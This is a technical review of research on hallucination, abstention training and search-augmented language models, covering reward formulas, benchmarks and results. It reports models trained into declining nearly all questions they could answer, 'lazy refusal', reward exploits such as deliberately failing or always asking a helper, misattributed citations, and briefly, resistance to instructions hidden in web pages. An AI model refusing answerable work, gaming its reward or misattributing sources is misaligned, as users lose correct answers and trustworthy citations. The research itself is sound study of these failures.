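*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) explains mathematically how a model can end up declining nearly everything, including questions it can answer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, and that it gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 4.5 for an error. Answering an easier question gains 0.45 points on average and answering a harder one loses 3.4, so the model should decline only the harder half.

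But training does not adjust each question separately, because the model uses shared internal signals to decide whether to answer. Answering everything loses an average of 1.475 points per question. Abstaining more often across all questions, easy and hard, quickly reduces this loss. The average reward rises towards zero, so the reward chart makes the training appear to be working.

Che and colleagues show that the penalty developers usually add for moving too far from the original model doesn't limit this shift. If the model answers with probability p, both the reward signal and the pull back towards the original model are multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.01%. Both are therefore close to zero once the model has almost stopped answering, and it can stay in that state for a very long time.

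In one experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on a mixture of questions designed so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 questions that it could answer well fell from 100% to less than 1%. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment, the reward signal was removed from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also largely stopped answering within ten steps, but began again after more than 6,000 steps. This was a single run, and both models came from the same family.

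GRPO introduces another problem once abstention is common. If a group contains just one answer and the rest are abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A 4.5-point penalty for an error then has the same effect as a 1-point penalty, so the model's threshold for answering falls from the intended 82% to 50%.

Che and colleagues' repair is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, c, in each answer. The reward is

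2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence. On its own, it would also reward deliberate failure on hard questions. A model with a 30% chance of being right that honestly reported 30% would earn 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Adding 2Y prevents this, because the honest attempt then earns 1.39.

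The developer sets a confidence threshold after training, and the software withholds any answer that falls below it, so one model can serve both a medical user who needs 90% confidence and a quiz player who accepts 50%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions after training, with 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, but they did not test whether a model could state it reliably in words.

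Their theory is consistent with TruthRL's success. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, which GRPO does not distort, and retrieved documents can make a model accurate enough that it no longer loses points by answering everything. The danger is greatest when penalties are high and questions are hard, which is also when developers have the most reason to want a model to abstain.

### Testing recall without search

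AA-Omniscience, a test built by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures what commercial models know and whether they abstain when unsure. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score, from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

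The test defines its hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate here is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it failed to get fully right, not the share of its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though 90% of its answers are true.

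At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best accuracy yet, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions. The hallucination rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

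The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not comparable with those from April. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a 4% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, consistent with the 4.2% in press reports. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, which balances right answers against wrong ones, at 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the questions it fails to get right, which is its hallucination rate.

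A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a model with under 2 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a 1-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, 1%.

The gaps between leading models suggest that knowing more facts does not by itself teach a model when to decline. Post-training probably accounts for much of the difference, because Gao and colleagues could make the same Llama model go from declining 6% of questions to none, or to more than half, just by changing its rewards. But the commercial models also differ in their pre-training data, size and reasoning settings, so their rankings alone cannot show how much post-training contributes. Some of the gap may reflect how models interpret the instruction to answer only if "confident",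 because the test gives no numerical confidence target. Wording can have a large effect. Kalai and colleagues found that one extra line of instructions made GPT-5-mini almost stop abstaining.

Developers now have a stronger reason to care about these results, because Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its general ranking of models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that guesses badly therefore loses points in a ranking of overall ability, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended.

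## How are models trained to search, and how much does it help?

Search can add correct answers, whereas training a model to abstain only removes wrong ones. The simplest way to provide search is to connect a trained model to a search engine without changing its weights. Developers can also train the model to decide when to search, what queries to write and which results to use.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They fine-tuned a pre-trained model together with an outside store of text. The resulting system set records on three question-answering tests and wrote more specific and factual text than a similar model without the store. The term now also covers adding retrieval to a model without training it. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) trained a model to use a web browser, using contractors' demonstrations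 of the task and comparisons of answers. Human demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, so later methods have mostly taken their training signal from a stronger model or from an answer key.

### Learning to search from labelled examples

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, used a stronger model. They trained Llama 2 to write four kinds of marker into its own text:

| Marker | What the model is judging | Possible values |
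|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Would outside documents help with the next sentence? | Yes, no, continue |
| Relevance | Does this passage help with the request? | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Does the passage back up what the sentence claims? | Fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | How well does the response serve the request? | 1 to 5 |

Ordinary training text contains no such markers, so Asai and colleagues had to add them:

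1. GPT-4 labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of marker.
2. These labels trained a "critic", a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds.
3. The critic went through 150,000 instructions and their answers, one sentence at a time. Where it judged that documents would help, a retriever fetched some, and the critic marked each passage's relevance and how well it supported the sentence. At the end of each answer it added a usefulness rating.
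4. The final model learned to predict this marked-up text in the usual way, except that the loss left out the retrieved passages.

After this training, the model writes the markers itself and no longer needs the critic. Before each sentence, it gives some probability to a "yes" for retrieval. If that probability passes a threshold, which was 0.2 on most tests, software fetches several passages and the model writes a candidate sentence from each. The software then ranks the candidates by

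score = p + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Here p is the probability of the sentence itself, and each other term is the share of probability that the model gives to the best value of that marker. Suppose one candidate has a p of 0.4, with scores of 0.9 for relevance, 0.3 for support and 0.8 for usefulness. Its total is 2.0. A second candidate has a p of 0.2, the same relevance, a support score of 0.8 and a usefulness score of 0.6. Its total is 2.2, so it is chosen even though it is half as probable. A developer can raise the weight on support without retraining the model. When Asai and colleagues did so, citations became more accurate but the writing less fluent.

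They compared Self-RAG with the original Llama 2 and with a version fine-tuned on the same 150,000 examples without markers or passages:

| Llama 2, 7B | PopQA | PubHealth | Biographies (FActScore) | Citation precision (ASQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 14.7% | 34.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Original model, search attached | 38.2% | 30.0% | 78.0% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the same examples, search attached | 48.7% | 64.3% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
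| Self-RAG | 54.9% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 66.9% |

On biographies, attaching search produced nearly all of the improvement, and Self-RAG's training added only three points. On PopQA's questions about rare subjects, Self-RAG beat attached search by 16.7 points, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 10.5 of them. On PubHealth, a test of judging whether public health claims are true, the original model did slightly worse with documents than without, which suggests that attaching search can hurt a model that cannot use it.

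The largest effect was on citations. ASQA requires long answers with sources, and citation precision measures whether the cited passages fully support the claims. Self-RAG scored 66.9% on citation precision, compared with 5.0% for the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned model had no practice in using passages, and ChatGPT reached 65.1% with search merely attached. Self-RAG did not improve on ASQA's measure of correctness, where it scored 30.0% and the fine-tuned model scored 31.0%.

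Self-RAG also learned when to search from GPT-4's labels of whether documents would help. Those labels couldn't account for which facts Llama 2 had stored, because the only way to find that out is to have Llama 2 try to answer.

### Learning to search from rewards

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, let a model learn by trial and error. They gave it no examples of good searches, only questions with known answers and instructions on the format. Each attempt runs as follows:

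1. The model reasons about the question. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers.
2. Software pauses the model, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages.
3. The model reasons about the passages, then either searches again or answers. It has at most four turns.
4. Software compares the final answer with the answer key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
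5. Reinforcement learning makes the model's choices in successful attempts more probable.

One Search-R1 test question asks for the city and state where the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. A model trained with the same kind of reward but no search identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 model searched for the fragrance, and the first result named Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. Although it already had the answer, it also looked up where McComb was before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as self-verification, but it may equally have been unnecessary, since the reward doesn't penalize extra searches.

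The second query depended on the result of the first, which is why a single search with the user's own words often fails on such questions. The model learned this sequence without being taught it, because an attempt that identified the singer and then looked up her birthplace was more likely to earn the reward than one that guessed.

The model does not write the retrieved passages, so Jin and colleagues leave them out of the loss, much as Zhao and colleagues left looked-up values out of theirs during pre-training. If the passages are included, each update also changes how likely the model is to produce Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with searching well. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% accuracy with the passages left out and 34.3% with them included.

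Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on these and five other sets. HotpotQA and Bamboogle require several facts to be combined. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the key:

| Qwen2.5, 7B | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, no search | 13.4 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
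| No further training, search attached | 34.9 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 29.7 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

Attaching search added about 12 points to the average, and Search-R1 added nearly 13 more. Its advantage over attached search was about 20 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 5.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter one.

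Some of this gain probably has little to do with search. Reinforcement learning without search also raised the average by 9.5 points, perhaps partly because the model learned to phrase answers in the same way as the answer key. Answers had to match the key exactly, so "McComb" alone would have been marked wrong. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained by reinforcement learning with one fixed search per question, but the main experiments did not include this comparison. The best evidence that the model learned to search well comes from Bamboogle, where accuracy more than doubled compared with attached search, even though neither training set came from Bamboogle.

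In these experiments, search made up for a smaller base model on PopQA but not on Bamboogle. The 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scored 37.8% on PopQA, compared with 27.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to answer from memory. On Bamboogle, the larger model scored 48.8% and the smaller one 26.4%. Search supplied obscure facts that the larger model had not stored, but it did less to help the smaller model combine facts.

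Like most benchmarks, Search-R1's reward encourages guessing, because the model gets no credit for admitting that a search found nothing. TruthRL's three reward values would address this by scoring an admission of not knowing above a wrong answer and below a correct one.

### Rewarding evidence as well as answers

A correct answer also earns the full reward when the model didn't use the search results to reach it. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated Search-R1's training on a 3-billion-parameter model and checked whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. On Bamboogle, accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers that were in the retrieved passages fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. The model had come to rely more on its memory. On MuSiQue, another test that requires combining facts, the share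 fell from 88.3% to 71.8%.

This can happen because GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose that n attempts at a question include a share h that found the answer in a passage. Liu and colleagues show that the advantages of those attempts add up to

n × h × (1 − h) × Δ ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and Δ is the accuracy of the attempts that found evidence minus the accuracy of those that did not. With five attempts, three of which found evidence, two of the three might answer correctly, along with one of the two that relied on memory. The total is then +0.41, so training favours finding evidence. If both attempts from memory happen to be right, Δ becomes negative and the total is −1. Training then discourages the attempts that found evidence, because one of them misread it.

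Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA) judges the searches and the answer separately. Searches up to the first one that returns the answer get extra credit, or less blame if the final answer is wrong. Later searches get less credit. A wrong answer gets more blame if the evidence was available, and a right answer gets slightly less credit if the model didn't use evidence it could have found. None of these adjustments exceeds 10% of the original advantage, so correctness remains the main signal. In a version without this limit, training collapsed.

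| Model | Training | Exactly right | Answer appeared in the passages | Right answers backed by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | None | 14.0% | 43.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Search-R1 | 37.4% | 45.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | GCA | 43.1% | 64.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3, 30B | None | 35.8% | 57.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3, 30B | Search-R1 | 46.3% | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3, 30B | GCA | 52.6% | 71.9% | 94.1% |

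The original problem looks smaller in these averages over seven tests than it did on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Search-R1 did not lower the overall share of answers with evidence for either model. GCA still raised the two models' accuracy, by 5.7 and 6.3 points. The smaller model improved mainly because it found the answer more often. When the passages contained the answer, it answered correctly 66% of the time with either method.

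GCA checks for evidence by simple string matching. It counts a passage as evidence even if the passage mentions McComb for an unrelated reason, and it misses evidence for yes-or-no answers because the model has to infer them. It also needs an answer key during training. Xie and colleagues' FENCE comes closer to checking a passage's content, but its reward is only as reliable as the model that does the checking.

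Several other methods reward individual searches. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) extracts facts from the search results, groups those that mean the same thing and uses repeated attempts to estimate how much each group contributes to success. *BiCAA* (2026) rewards a search that makes the right answer more probable. Repeating old evidence can have the same effect, so it also checks whether the search supports later reasoning in a way that earlier searches did not.

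It is hard to say which successor is strongest because papers use different metrics and report different results for the same method. BiCAA reports average scores of 53.0 and 54.4 for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but these are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Search-R1's average for the 3-billion-parameter model is 33.6% in Jin and colleagues' GRPO experiment, 37.4% in Liu and colleagues' repetition, and 39.8% in *PiCA* (2026), which uses F1. GCA has the best average in its own comparison, but an earlier method, GiGPO, scored within a point of it on average and far higher on Bamboogle.

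### Charging for searches

Training that doesn't penalize searches gives a model no incentive to learn which questions it can answer from memory. The number of searches grew during Search-R1's training, and a version trained on HotpotQA in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) searched three times for every question. That paper's method, MASH, reduces the reward for a correct answer with each search. A model trained this way should search only when it cannot answer from memory, so a search becomes a sign of uncertainty. Developers can then remove the search engine and treat any attempt to search as "I don't know".

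The simplest of the three penalties they tried gives a right answer a reward of

λ^(m − n)

where m is the number of searches in the attempt, and n is the smallest number in any successful attempt at the same question. A wrong answer earns nothing. On Natural Questions, λ was 0.5. If one attempt succeeds from memory, a right answer after one search earns 0.5, and after two it earns 0.25. If every successful attempt needed at least one search, the first search is free. The strictest penalty, which worked best overall, gives zero to any attempt that searched when another succeeded without searching.

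Training with these penalties was unstable at first. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the strictest penalty stopped searching and reached only 27% accuracy. Gul and colleagues therefore began with a short round of fine-tuning on 1,000 questions, in which a larger model searched zero, one or two times at random. These examples were meant to make the model vary how often it searched, and more than a third of them ended in a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning then taught the model when searching was worthwhile.

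With search available, the trained 3-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as Search-R1 and searched much less. On Natural Questions, it answered 56.4% of questions correctly with an average of 0.64 searches, while Search-R1 answered 57.3% correctly with one. On HotpotQA, it answered 53.3% correctly with 1.1 searches, while Search-R1 answered 56.3% correctly with three. An AI judge graded these answers, so the figures are higher than exact matching would give.

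Without search, the published figures convert into shares of all questions as follows. DPO is a form of preference training, used here to teach abstention directly:

| Test | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Prompting with examples | 23.4% | 31.7% | 44.9% |
| Natural Questions | DPO | 22.3% | 17.4% | 60.3% |
| Natural Questions | MASH | 20.9% | 15.5% | 63.6% |
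| HotpotQA | Prompting with examples | 14.7% | 32.0% | 53.3% |
| HotpotQA | DPO | 19.9% | 17.6% | 62.5% |
| HotpotQA | MASH | 17.3% | 11.6% | 71.1% |

MASH did about as well as DPO, although it was trained without information about which questions it could answer. It was more cautious, declining 31% of the HotpotQA questions that the base model always got right, compared with 12% for DPO. However, the same model can also search for an answer instead of declining. When Gul and colleagues trained both on HotpotQA and tested them on Natural Questions, DPO got 24.4% right, while MASH got 18.3% right without search and 51.2% with it.

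The decision not to search is still weak evidence that the model knows the answer, because more than 40% of the answers it gave from memory were wrong. The penalty for searching may contribute to this. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right after one search, and another attempt has succeeded from memory. With λ at 0.5, searching has an expected reward of 0.3, so guessing scores higher on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds 30%. KARL has a similar weakness because it also treats a single success as proof that a question is answerable. A developer who cares more about avoiding errors than about limiting searches would want a much smaller penalty.

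Gul and colleagues also tried replacing the search engine with a helper that always returned the right answer. Every model learned within 50 training steps to ask for help on every question, whatever the penalty. Gul and colleagues point out that this amounts to training abstention directly, with a reward for abstaining that falls between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The outcome resembles the constant abstention that Che and colleagues later analysed. MASH seems to avoid it partly because real search engines are unreliable, so asking is not always safe.

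### Search in commercial models

Research on small models leaves open how much search helps the systems that people use. OpenAI has measured errors in real ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on, in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model, with browsing | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
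| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

All four models could browse, yet gpt-5-thinking made errors at about a third of o3's rate. The figures imply roughly 0.3 false claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3, with about the same number of true claims, so the lower rate did not come from saying much less. Search access evidently does not determine how truthful a model is. The newer model may be better at searching or at reading what it finds, or it may have learned more in training, and the chart cannot distinguish between these explanations.

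Error rates with browsing were lower still on prompts that ask for long factual answers. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking had rates of 0.7% and 0.8% on two LongFact prompt sets and 1.0% on FActScore's biographies. Two years earlier, nearly a fifth of the claims in Self-RAG's biographies were unsupported, though that test used a different grader.

These charts show how many errors remain with search, but not how many errors search removed. Comparing them with GPT-5's results without search on AA-Omniscience would be misleading, because those questions are harder than the ones users ordinarily ask. Measuring the effect of search requires testing the same model on the same questions with browsing on and off.

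Documentation for newer models does not always make such comparisons easy. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized the system card for GPT-6 Astra for not always properly explaining how OpenAI ran its evaluations. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could search.

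OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report progress on one part of deciding what to believe, which is resisting instructions hidden in web pages to take control of the model. The share of these attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% after training against an automated attacker. But a model can ignore a malicious instruction and still repeat a false statement from the same page.

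Performance without search also matters, because a model has to notice a gap in its knowledge before it will look anything up. Anthropic found that, without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more right answers and more wrong answers.

SimpleQA scores show roughly how much search helps with short factual questions. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, an unsigned web page, lists scores of 38.2% for GPT-4o and 42.6% for o1, and reports that leaderboard scores above 90% usually involve browsing or other tools. These scores come from different systems, so the gap may not be due to search alone. The high scores do suggest that SimpleQA has become too easy to separate systems that can search. A single good page often answers one of its questions. On the harder HalluHard test, Fan and colleagues still found frequent hallucination in models with web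 search.

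## When does search fail to prevent hallucination?

A model with a search engine can still skip the search, find nothing useful, find pages that disagree, or cite a real page that does not contain the claim. Short factual questions rarely expose these failures. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, so Fan and colleagues built HalluHard for questions that one good page cannot answer.

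### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Experts in each field reviewed them. One legal question is whether someone can testify that a mechanic on trial for assault told them, the night before the crime, that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and the rest have more than 1,000.

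Each conversation has three turns. After the opening question, a second language model plays the user, reads the conversation so far and asks a follow-up. Every question carries an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. An automatic judge then checks the answers:

1. A language model extracts the factual claims and their citations. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions each from law, research and medicine, and sampled five claims from each response.
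2. The judge searches the web for each claim, in up to five rounds, and stops once it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and keeps the passages closest to the claim.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether the source supports the claim. If it cannot decide, it hands the claim to a model that can search freely.

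The full text matters because search snippets often leave out the sentence that would settle the question. SAFE, an older automatic checker that reads only snippets, agreed with human annotators about a source's content 81.8% of the time, about six percentage points less than HalluHard's judge. HalluHard's judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real, so it is better at spotting invented references than at deciding what a real paper supports. These figures come from only ten responses, all to research questions, which took the two annotators about ten hours to label.

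Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole response. It counts the response as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the Python library pandas. The coding figures are therefore shares of responses, while the others are shares of claims, and HalluHard's overall average mixes the two.

### What search changed

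Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search:

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
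| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, with research and medicine accounting for more than 90% of the improvement. The rate rose slightly in two cases, by 3.3 points for Opus in coding and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in law.

Search did not visibly help in either case, but neither increase is good evidence that it did harm. With about 600 coding responses or 1,500 legal claims per model, chance alone would produce gaps this large roughly one time in five.

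The subject alone does not explain these two results, because search helped Opus in law and halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in coding. Each model used its own company's search tool at the default settings, so the results depend on the tool as well as the model. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. The evidence on search therefore comes from two models from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

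### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each check failed. Search cut Opus's false references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but the cited sources still failed to support 29.5% of claims. The overall rate counts a claim once if it fails either check. Subtracting the false references from it gives the share of claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't say:

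| Research questions | False reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false references. It misattributed claims to real sources almost as often with search as without. Even when the source was real, it failed to support the claim about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Opus.

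One cause is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may then have only a title and a snippet, and must either stop there or fill in the details from memory. Memory is a poor source for a paper's detailed findings because they often appear only in the paper itself, while its title appears all over the web.

Claude also cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing pages that are easier to read but less useful to someone who needs the original result.

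In law, language models still hallucinate even with better access to documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search the companies' own legal databases. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 did without such a database. A response counted as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. In one case, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, so checking that the citation existed would not have caught the error.

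Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from this study's question set, but the two hallucination rates are not comparable because Magesh and colleagues graded whole responses, while HalluHard's rate is based on individual claims. The tools they tested also date from 2024.

### Failing to search

A model must notice a gap in its knowledge before it will search. Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to test whether models notice these gaps. Some were about obscure but real things, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were worded the same way but were about artworks and papers that did not exist.

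The models tended to decline questions about invented items and hallucinate about obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one has just enough to prompt a guess. The experiment measured whether models answered or abstained, not whether they searched. But if models also use familiarity to decide when to search, they will tend to skip the search on subjects they only partly remember, where they need it most.

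Long conversations also cause false confidence, because the model rereads its own earlier answers. If it treats an earlier answer as established, it may not search to check it. In the three fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn appeared again. In coding, the rate fell, apparently because users' requests narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

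### Pages that disagree

HalluHard's judge checks claims against the sources that the model cites. A model can therefore pass when it faithfully repeats a false claim from a cited page, even though the user is still misinformed. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat retrieval errors as a separate problem from hallucination.

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of factual questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models such as GPT-4.1 almost never correctly answered the questions in the hardest set, SEAL-0. Another set, LongSEAL, tests whether a model can pick out the useful document from among many others.

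On SEAL-0, OpenAI's o3 answered 17.1% of questions correctly and o4-mini 6.3%, although both could search. Pham and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, so these scores are weak evidence of how often an ordinary search goes wrong. Both models are also well over a year old. Still, the test shows that a model can search, reason at length about the results, and rely on the wrong page.

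Training methods that teach models to search give them little practice at handling sources that conflict. Search-R1, for example, trained models to search Wikipedia, where articles seldom contradict one another outright, and it did not directly reward them for judging which of two sources to trust.

### Documents that do not contain the answer

Sometimes the retrieved pages are accurate and agree with each other but don't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues studied this case in *Sufficient Context* (2025). They call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. A language model can apply this label without knowing the right answer.

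Larger models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did well when the documents contained enough information to answer the question. When the documents didn't, these models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Related but inadequate text seems to have made the model more likely to answer without making it much more likely to be right.

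The untrained Llama model in Wei and colleagues' TruthRL experiments also declined less often with documents than without, though its error rate hardly rose.

Insufficient documents can still help by supplying one step of an answer or helping a model recall what it learned in training, and models in the Google study often answered correctly with them. A rule that made the model decline whenever the documents were insufficient would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the label for whether the documents were sufficient with the model's own confidence to decide when it should decline. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the model answered.

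### Rewarding a model for admitting that a search failed

A model rewarded only for right answers still does best to guess when a search fails, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading implies. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy called Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL) in *To Answer or to Abstain*. The model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an amount that depends on the question for declining to answer.

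To set that amount, they first measure p, the share of attempts at the question that a model trained without any reward for declining gets right. Anything below 5% counts as 5%. The base reward for declining is

1 − p^γ

where γ (gamma) is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes declining less attractive:

| Earlier success rate (p) | Reward for declining, γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
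|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Because a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each figure is also the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining. For the question with a 40% success rate and γ at 0.2, the model does better to decline if a search turns up nothing and a guess has a 5% chance of being right. It does better to answer if the search finds a relevant page and the chance rises to 80%. Although the reward is the same in both cases, the model can still learn from it to respond to what the search found.

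This works less well on questions that the model usually gets right. When p is 90%, declining gets a reward of only 0.02, so guessing after a failed search scores higher even if the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. A user would presumably want the model to apply the same standard of confidence whether or not it usually gets the question right.

Low courage settings discourage what Zhang and colleagues call lazy refusal, in which a model declines because searching is harder work. A second guard watches how often the model declines across each batch of training questions. The expected rate, e, is the average base reward in the batch. If the actual rate, a, is higher, the reward for declining becomes

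base − (base + 1) × (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

If the base reward for declining is 0.17 and the model declines 60% of the time instead of the expected 20%, the reward falls to about −0.42, below the 0 for a wrong answer. If the model declines too rarely, a similar formula raises the reward towards 1. This adjustment has to take effect early, before the model falls into the "abstention trap" and stops learning.

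Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which all require combining several facts. In the main version, the model first learned from 5,000 examples of searching by a stronger model. The published averages convert into these shares of all questions:

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
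| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

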